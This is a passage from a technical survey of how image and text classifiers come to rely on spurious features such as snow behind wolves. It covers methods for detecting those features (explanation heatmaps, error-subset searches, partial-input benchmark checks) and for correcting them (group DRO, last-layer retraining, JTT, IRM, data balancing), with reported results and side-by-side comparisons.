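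The successes required a lot of tuning. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and plotting methods. They knew which feature they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce the results.

The test was hard because most minority groups had only 10 of the 1,000 images, a far smaller share than the tagged horse photographs had. Some of the failures may also have revealed real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this. The hair-colour heatmaps grouped by background colour, and those for one tissue set grouped by a black bar that appeared in only one class.

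### Explanations when the user suspects nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a spurious feature that the user does not already suspect. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to one class. They compared these networks' explanations with those from networks that did not rely on the added feature. The table shows results for the tag and one common kind of heatmap, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1.

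| Similarity between | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of a network that uses the tag, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Heatmap of a network that ignores the tag, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Heatmaps of the two networks for images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when it relied on it, and on dog photographs even more. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. For images without a tag, the two networks' heatmaps did differ, but a user normally has only one network and can't make that comparison. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

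The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user defines with examples. It gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it detected the tag and the stripes only when the user tested for them.

In another study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for classifiers that used a spurious feature was 4. Explanations lowered it to 3 among people who had no warning about spurious features, so they became less confident but did not reject the classifier. Among those who had a warning, the median was 2 with TCAV and 3 with the other explanations. LIME's highlights seemed more helpful to the 27 students who judged the wolf classifier, but snow is easy to see, and the photographs they saw included two revealing mistakes by the classifier.

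In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. In a simple test with images of shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for showing a known spurious feature, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues instead test whether a second classifier can tell from an explanation whether the network it explains has the shortcut. For each added feature, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the rest to test it, where guessing would score 50%.

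| Added feature | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

The explanations contain information about the shortcut, although Cardozo and colleagues say people often cannot perceive it. This finding does not solve the problem of unknown features, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which had the shortcut it had to detect. An investigator usually has one network and no examples of its shortcut.

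### Searching for errors and associations

Another approach is to look for patterns in a model's mistakes. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for doing this. Domino finds groups of images on which a classifier does badly and describes them in words, using embeddings shared by images and text. Distill finds a direction in the embeddings that is typical of errors and looks for phrases that match it. If a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, a good search would return wolves without snow and huskies on snow.

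A search through many subsets will also find some on which the model has low accuracy by chance. If a model is 90% accurate on every kind of image, its accuracy will be 75% or less on about 43 of 1,000 random subsets of 20 images. The investigator should therefore test the model on new images of the same kind as those in any suspicious subset.

Searching for errors requires a task with right answers, which image retrieval often lacks. SPELUNKA looks instead for features that are unusually common among a vision-language model's top results. One model writes a caption for every image, and another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. SPELUNKA then merges terms with the same meaning, ranks the images by their relevance to a query and calculates, for each term,

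$$\Delta = \text{share of top results with the term} - \text{share of all images with the term}.$$

For the query "person" in a collection of faces, one model's top results had a higher share of images described as "Asian woman" (by 18.7 percentage points), "Asian man" (16.9) and "smiling" (12.3) than the whole collection. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. In a second collection, 14 of 15 such differences across several models had the same sign as in the first.

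Parent and colleagues prove that an inaccurate captioning model does not change the direction of the expected result. If the captions mention a feature for 60% of images that have it and 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10. But the proof assumes that these rates are the same for the top results as for all images. Suppose 40% of the people in each set are smiling, but the captions mention 80% of the smiles in the top results, which are mostly close-ups, and only 60% of smiles overall. SPELUNKA would then report an 8-point difference that does not exist.

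On jewellery images, 16 of SPELUNKA's terms predicted which images ranked in the top 5% with an ROC area of 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best adapted rival. With only two terms, SPELUNKA did worse than that rival (0.56 versus 0.63). SPELUNKA's test on Waterbirds is less informative because it shows only that words such as "water" and "forest" were common in the captions, not that a model linked them to a kind of bird.

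### Withholding part of the input

When the benchmark itself is in doubt, a partial-input test can check it by withholding information that the task should require. In natural language inference, a classifier that sees only the second sentence, the hypothesis, should do no better than always choosing the most common label. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which hypothesis-only classifiers scored well above that level. Gururangan and colleagues used such a classifier to divide test sets into easy and hard examples.

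For questions about images, the equivalent test is to withhold the image, as Zou and colleagues did with vision-language judges. Brown and colleagues point out that this shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. They propose that designers test for such patterns before releasing a benchmark.

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
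2. Fine-tune a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without images.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.

The table shows their results with Qwen2-7B. The score is the average probability of the correct option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close the answer was.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change in points |
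|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, which makes patterns easy to learn. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2." In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 questions. On MMMU, the model learned little from training, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably using knowledge acquired in pretraining.

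Benchmark designers can remove the most predictable questions. For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters that removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. A fine-tuned video model's score fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with the video and from 44.7 to 32.0 without it, so the benefit of seeing the video rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of questions at random left the benefit at 12.4 points. An automatic version, which repeatedly removes the most predictable questions and retests the rest, raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7. The filters also changed what the benchmark measures, because they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

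### What each method cannot show

| Method | What it cannot show |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | Errors linked to a feature that nobody recorded |
| Data from another site | Which feature caused a drop, or whether a shortcut works at both sites |
| Edited inputs | How often the feature decides predictions in ordinary use |
| Counterfactual explainers | Cues that the generative model cannot reproduce |
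| LIME | Whether the model treats other inputs in the same way |
| SpRAy | Whether the cue behind a cluster is relevant to the task |
| Searches for high-error subsets | A shortcut that causes no errors in the available data |
| SPELUNKA | Whether an association is false or harmful |
| Partial-input tests | Whether a model still uses the pattern when it has the full input |

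## Training methods that reduce reliance on spurious features

If a classifier turns out to recognize wolves by the snow behind them, an investigator can train it differently or collect different data. The choice of training method depends on what is known about the examples. Some methods need a group label, such as "wolf without snow," for every training example, while others need these labels only for a small validation set. Other methods need a record of where each example came from, or a person who can recognize the spurious feature.

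### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues state its goal as

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In the first worked example, ERM chose the snow rule for its lower average loss. The highest group loss is 1 for the snow rule and 0.12 for the shape rule, so group DRO chooses the shape rule.

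The training algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1.

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, multiplying the gradient by the group's weight.

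Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 90% when the presence or absence of snow matches the species and 10% when it doesn't. Its loss is 0.105 in each of the two large groups and 2.303 in each of the two minority groups. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, ten updates per group change the weights from 25% each to 5% for each large group and 45% for each minority group. The model then learns mostly from the minority groups until their losses fall. The reweighting adds less than 5% to the training time.

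Sagawa and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of group DRO and ERM under the three training regimes described earlier.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. An overparameterized network that fits every training example has a loss close to zero on every group, so it is nearly optimal by both average and worst-group training loss, even if it does badly on new images of waterbirds on land.

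A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the training method affects which groups the network fits well. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM reached only 35.7% training accuracy on the worst group, while group DRO reached 97.5%. The penalty also made training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy. On MultiNLI, the sentence task, the penalty did not help but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

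Models still generalize worse on small groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training would give more weight to small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. If $C$ is too large, accuracy improves on the small groups but falls on the large ones.

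A seemingly simpler alternative to group DRO is to give each group a fixed weight that makes up for its size. After tuning, this method's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, worse than ERM. Fixed weights correct for how rare a group is, but not for how hard it is to classify. In a constructed non-convex example with two data points, group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights give a worst-case loss of 1.0.

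The main practical drawback of group DRO is that someone must label the spurious feature in every training example. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so two classes and five such features make 64 groups, many of which may be nearly empty.

### Recent extensions of group DRO

Group DRO protects against changes in group sizes, but it assumes that the training examples in each group are typical of that group. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not be. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* showed how much worse existing methods perform when the mix of species within a minority group changes. Its proposed method trains the model to withstand both the worst mix of groups and the worst shift of each example's embedding within a small distance. This distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$,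 where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so on Waterbirds it is about eight times as large for the smallest group, with 56 images, as for the largest, with 3,498.

Moving the embeddings can prepare the classifier for birds that differ from all 56, which reweighting those 56 images could not do. The paper reports strong results on both its altered test sets and the standard ones. But the directions of movement are only a guess at how new birds will differ, and someone has to choose the overall distance.

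Park and colleagues add a penalty that acts on the embedding directly. In their formula for worst-group error, the error rises with $s$, the model's response to a change of background, and falls with $c$, its response to a change of label. Their method, SCER, therefore adds

$$\lambda_{\text{spur}}\, s - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, c$$

to the worst-group loss. It computes both quantities from the average embedding of each group, so it needs group labels as well.

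SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, while Park and colleagues list group DRO at 78.6% and 89.0%. The Waterbirds comparison is misleading because Sagawa and colleagues obtained 91.4% there with tuned group DRO. On the other two image benchmarks in Park and colleagues' comparison, SCER led group DRO by about one point or less. ElRep, a 2025 method that penalizes the size of the embeddings, matched SCER on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy on MetaShift, one of those other two benchmarks, was 72.1%, below ERM's 82.6%.

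### Balancing the groups by discarding data

The simplest use of group labels is to discard examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, then train by ERM. As explained earlier, this removes the link between snow and species, and it works better than upweighting in large models.

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest can discard most of the data. Balancing Waterbirds this way leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images. Idrissi and colleagues (2021) still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA with this method. Their networks were pretrained, so they did not have to learn to recognize birds from 224 images alone. On MultiNLI, balancing leaves about 9,100 of 206,175 sentence pairs, and worst-group accuracy was only 68.9%, not much better than ERM.

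Progressive data expansion (PDE), a method by Deng and colleagues, avoids some of this waste. It starts training on a group-balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data, in the hope that the network learns the core features first. Park and colleagues list PDE's worst-group accuracy as 90.3% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA.

Balancing only the classes requires no group labels, and *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that it can improve accuracy on minority groups. It can work when the group with the lowest accuracy belongs to a rare class, as waterbirds on land do. But it would change nothing in the original table of wolves and huskies, where the classes are already equal in size.

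### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether shortcuts come from the embedding or from the way the last layer uses it. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

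| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks trained on biased data recognized birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. They had learned the core features, but the background outweighed them. Suppose an embedding has one number for shape and one for snow, with positive values indicating a wolf, and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 1.5. A wolf on bare ground, with values of +1 and −1, then scores −0.5, so the network classifies it as a husky. Setting the weight for snow to zero corrects the mistake without changing the embedding.

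Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this in three steps.

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take a small held-out set with group labels and discard examples until its groups are equally large.
3. Discard the network's last layer and train a new one on this balanced set, leaving the other layers unchanged.

The new last layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The penalty helps because the embedding can have more numbers than the balanced set has examples. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They compared the result with other methods on the three tasks already described and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of religions and other demographic groups.

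| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on three of the tasks, although it used group labels only from the validation set. Once the embeddings are available, DFR can retrain the last layer on more than a million images in minutes on one graphics processor, whereas group DRO requires training the whole network several times to find good settings.

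The experiment suggests that networks often learn core features in ordinary training but underuse them. Pretraining contributed to the result on Waterbirds, since the network had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on images that joined a simple digit to a harder picture, as Shah and colleagues had done. When the digit always matched the label, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still identify the harder picture if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. If it was a car or truck, the new layer could identify it well only if the digit didn't match the label in some training images, but 1% was enough.

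The last layer cannot use information that the embedding lacks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They train the new classifier on features selected from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

In a test using images whose texture and shape conflicted, retraining only the last layer reduced reliance on texture much less than training a whole network did. A network trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of the images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

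DFR also needs held-out examples from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training examples works less well, perhaps because the network has already memorized the exceptions among them. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the features on one part of the training data and the classifier on the rest. This addresses group DRO's tendency to overfit small groups and adds only one setting, the size of the split. But splitting the data leaves fewer minority examples for each step, and a minority group may have only 56 images to begin with.

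### Learning from a first model's mistakes

When the groups in the training data are unlabelled, an ordinary model's mistakes can help identify them. If the model relies on snow, the examples it misclassifies are the ones that should get more weight. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a two-stage method known as JTT.

1. Train a first model by ERM for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it misclassifies, the error set $E$.
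2. Train a second model from the start, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times.

The second model minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

In the original table of 1,000 photographs, a first model that used only snow would misclassify the 100 exceptions. With $\lambda = 9$, each minority group of 50 would count as 450, the same as the large groups. Training of the first model has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example has an empty error set. The first model must also rely on snow, because if it used shape, its mistakes would mostly be blurred or mislabelled photographs, and the second model would learn too much from those.

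JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. Averaged over the four tasks, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. Its average accuracy was about 4 points lower than that of the best method on each task.

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to examine the first model's error set. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up only 19.1% of the error set, so the set had about 257 images. By the paper's figures, around half of the set showed waterbirds on water, which follow the usual pattern. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so the first model misclassified many of them whatever the background. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. JTT therefore owes part of its success on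 Waterbirds to correcting class imbalance.

Two related methods adjust the weights throughout training. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two models simultaneously. The first model's loss emphasizes easy examples, and the second model's loss gives more weight to examples the first fits poorly. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over a fixed share of examples, those with the highest current loss. Liu and colleagues tuned all three methods twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy.

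| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without group labels in the validation set, all three did worse than ERM tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy favours weaker regularization and longer training, which let a network fit the exceptions without learning from them. JTT therefore still needs some group labels, though only a few. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with 119 validation images, but 76.0% with half as many.

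Keeping the error set fixed also seems to help. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. Under CVaR DRO, the examples with the highest loss kept changing, so the method sometimes gave extra weight to as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

### Inferring the groups

Another approach is to predict the missing group labels and then use a method that requires them. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) trains a model to predict the spurious feature, using a small set of examples where people have labelled it. It then applies that model to the rest of the training data and runs group DRO. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, SSA reached 89.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. This is close to group DRO with true labels, probably because water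 and gender are easy to recognize. People might be unable to label even a few examples if the spurious feature is a subtle difference between hospitals' X-rays.

Other methods look for groups without being given any examples of the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists several, including some that cluster embeddings and one that compares the training data with a reference data set. However, the clusters may not match the spurious feature, as Delzer and Bender found with SpRAy.

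A wrong partition limits what group DRO can achieve. If an inferred group of 100 photographs contains the 50 wolves without snow and 50 of the wolves on snow, the snow rule is wrong on only half of the group, so its highest group loss falls from 1 to 0.5. Group DRO would still reject the snow rule in this case. But if the group contained 500 wolves, including the same 50 without snow, the highest loss would be 0.1, and group DRO would choose the snow rule over the shape rule, whose highest loss is 0.12.

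### Finding rules that hold in every environment

Sometimes people know where the data came from but not which feature is spurious. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90%. The association between cows and green differs between the countries but the shape of a cow does not, so comparing the countries can help identify green as the spurious feature. Practitioners usually shuffle the photographs together, which removes the information needed for this comparison.

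Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the sources apart as environments. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which one classifier $w$ is the best choice in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \in \underset{\bar{w}}{\arg\min}\; R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ is the classifier $w$ applied to the representation $\Phi$. A representation that includes the green background violates the condition because the best classifier differs between the countries.

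This problem is very hard to solve directly, because each environment requires its own search for the best classifier. The practical version trains a single model $f$ and adds a penalty:

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \left. \frac{\partial R^e(w f)}{\partial w} \right|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The number $w$ multiplies all the model's scores. The derivative is zero when making the model more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

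Suppose snow matches the species in 80% of one collection and 90% of another, while shape matches it in 75% of both. A model trained on the pooled data using only snow assigns its predictions a probability of 85%. This is too high for the first collection and too low for the second, so the derivatives in the IRM penalty are +0.087 and −0.087. A model that uses only shape can assign 75% in both collections and has no penalty. Its total loss is higher, 1.12 against 0.85, so ERM selects the snow model. IRM selects the shape model once the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 19.

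Minimizing the highest loss over the two collections would not have this effect. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such robust training amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the losses in each environment. In the example, no weighting of 80% and 90% makes snow a worse guide than shape. Group DRO avoids this limitation because its groups separate the exceptions from the other photographs.

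Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examine how many environments IRM needs. In their model, core features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while $d$ environmental features have a relation that varies. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer, its solution also uses environmental features.

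For example, suppose snow and fog are numerical features with the same amount of random variation everywhere. In one valley, wolves differ from huskies by 3 units of snow and 1 of fog, and in another by 1 of snow and 3 of fog. Neither feature is stable, but their sum differs by 4 in both valleys, so IRM does not rule it out. A third valley in which each feature differs by 1 would show that the sum is unstable too, because it would differ by only 2 there. Photographs can vary in hundreds of such ways, but few data sets contain photographs from hundreds of recorded places.

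With two environments and many environmental features, a predictor that uses only environmental features can even have a lower training loss than the best predictor based on core features. These results assume unlimited data from each environment, so a larger sample would not help.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors nearly satisfy the IRM objective and perform well on the training environments, yet make the same predictions as ERM on almost all cases from a sufficiently different environment. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label there, accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training will find such predictors, but their existence means that a low value of the IRM objective does not guarantee good performance in a new environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that Arjovsky and colleagues'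 main guarantee for IRM covers only linear representations and classifiers, and requires sufficiently diverse environments.

### Using a person's knowledge of the feature

A person who knows the spurious feature can specify it to the training procedure more directly than through group labels. Delzer and Bender describe three ways to do this.

Right for the Right Reasons, a method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017, penalizes a model for using parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. If $a_j$ measures how much pixel $j$ contributed to the prediction, a penalty of this kind can take the form

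$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{irrelevant}} a_j^2.$$

The penalty suits cues like a hospital tag, which covers pixels that have nothing to do with the disease. It requires a mask for each image, unless the tag is always in the same place. It can't separate a colour cast from the tissue underneath, because both occupy the same pixels. It also depends on how each pixel's contribution is measured. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps, which rely on such measures, can miss a cue such as blur.

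Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on a network's internal features instead of its pixels, so it can deal with a cue that covers the whole image. It uses examples with and without the spurious feature to find the direction $v$ in which the feature changes the embedding $z$. One variant, P-ClArC, suppresses the component in this direction. In its simplest form, with $v$ of length 1, this means replacing $z$ with

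$$z' = z - (v^\top z)\, v.$$

Suppose a photograph has the embedding (3, 2), where the first number represents shape and the second represents snow. Projecting out the snow direction $v = (0, 1)$ gives (3, 0), which keeps the shape and removes the snow. But if most of the snowy examples show wolves, the estimated direction will include some wolf shape. Projecting out $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, for example, gives (0.96, −0.72), which loses most of the evidence about shape. The examples used to estimate $v$ should therefore include both species, each with and without snow.

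P-ClArC requires little computation. RR-ClArC, a later variant, keeps the spurious feature's direction in the embedding but penalizes the network during training for sensitivity to that direction, so the network can adapt its other features. Both methods need labels that show which examples contain the spurious feature.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) does not need group labels. It adds altered images to the training data.

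1. Use a counterfactual explainer to change an image just enough to reverse the model's prediction.
2. Have a person, or another reliable source, decide which class the altered image really shows.
3. Add the image to the training data with that label, retrain the model and repeat.

If the explainer replaces the snow behind a wolf with grass and the model's prediction changes to "husky," the person still labels the picture "wolf," which adds another wolf without snow to the data. If the explainer changes the animal into a husky, the person agrees with the model, and the picture strengthens the link between the animal's appearance and its label. The model's errors thus determine which pictures to add, and nobody has to identify the spurious feature beforehand.

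Like all counterfactual explainers, CFKD may be unable to separate two features that always appeared together in the images used to train the explainer. Delzer and Bender nevertheless found it the most consistently effective of the methods they compared on small image sets in which very few images broke the spurious correlation.

### Collecting data that break the correlation

All these methods are meant to reproduce the effect of better training data, and Kirichenko and colleagues' results on Waterbirds give a rough measure of that effect. Plain ERM reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group when the backgrounds in the training data were unrelated to the birds, compared with 73.8% on the usual biased data. Group DRO and DFR reached 91.4% and 92.9% with biased training data, so a good method can make up for nearly all of the bias on this dataset.

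To teach a classifier to ignore a spurious feature, the training data must include that feature and vary it independently of the label. The network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5% on such images, but only 75.2% on birds with ordinary backgrounds, which it had had no opportunity to learn to ignore.

Collecting new data is also safer when the existing data contain no exceptions to the spurious pattern. Suppose every wolf in the training data stands on snow and no husky does, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. Group DRO then cannot measure a loss for wolves without snow, and subsampling has no such images to keep. If JTT's first model uses snow, it makes no training errors, so its error set is empty. If the link between wolves and snow holds in every environment, IRM treats it as stable. A person could still mark the snow as irrelevant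 or generate counterfactual images, but checking the result would require real photographs of wolves on bare ground.

A representative sample reproduces correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. To weaken that correlation in the training data, a collector would have to seek out waterbirds on land and overrepresent them.

Collecting enough exceptions for the whole training set may be expensive, but DFR needs far fewer. The Waterbirds validation set from which Kirichenko and colleagues drew their balanced examples has only about 1,200 images. Someone with a biased data set and a limited budget could therefore train on that data, photograph a few hundred exceptions in varied places, then retrain the last layer on some of the photographs and test the classifier on the rest.

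## How the correction methods compare when tested side by side

Researchers who propose a correction method usually also choose the data sets, the rival methods and how carefully to tune each one. Studies that tune every method the same way have mostly found smaller differences between methods, and in some of these studies ERM did as well as the specialized methods.

### Well-tuned standard training

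Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a testbed for methods that learn from several sources of data and are then tested on a new one. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image collections. For each collection, they hid one source, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings per method and hidden source and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

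They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The last one in the table uses images from the hidden source, which nobody would have in practice.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training source, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
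| Images from the hidden source | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also outperformed the best published results for specialized methods on four of the collections. They suspect that this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning, and they note that the rival methods might also improve with the same techniques.

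One collection, made up of coloured digits, is an important exception to the averages. The link between colour and label differs between its sources. With settings chosen on the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With settings chosen on the hidden source, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could therefore find a better rule, but testing on images from the training sources did not identify the settings that produced it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

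DomainBed is less informative about group DRO, because its groups were the sources, not combinations of a label and a spurious feature. Minimizing the highest loss over sources may not rule out a shortcut that works in all of them, as in the example with two collections of wolf photographs.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced *WILDS*, a benchmark of distribution shifts "in the wild." According to *Change is Hard*, it covers both data from new sources and changes in group shares, but its creators tested only four methods on five data sets.

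### Simple balancing against specialized methods

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared ERM, JTT and group DRO with four simple ways of balancing the data. They tried 50 random settings per method on each of Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and trained with each setting five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four data sets, for each way they chose the settings.

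| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| Discarding examples to balance groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Sampling groups equally often | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Sampling classes equally often | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Discarding examples to balance classes | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |

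Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it was more than 8 points ahead of every other method. On the other three data sets, discarding examples to balance the groups averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Discarding was also about seven times faster.

Group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training. The best method that used them in training scored about 4 points higher than the best method that did not. Choosing settings without them lowered scores by 10 to 24 points.

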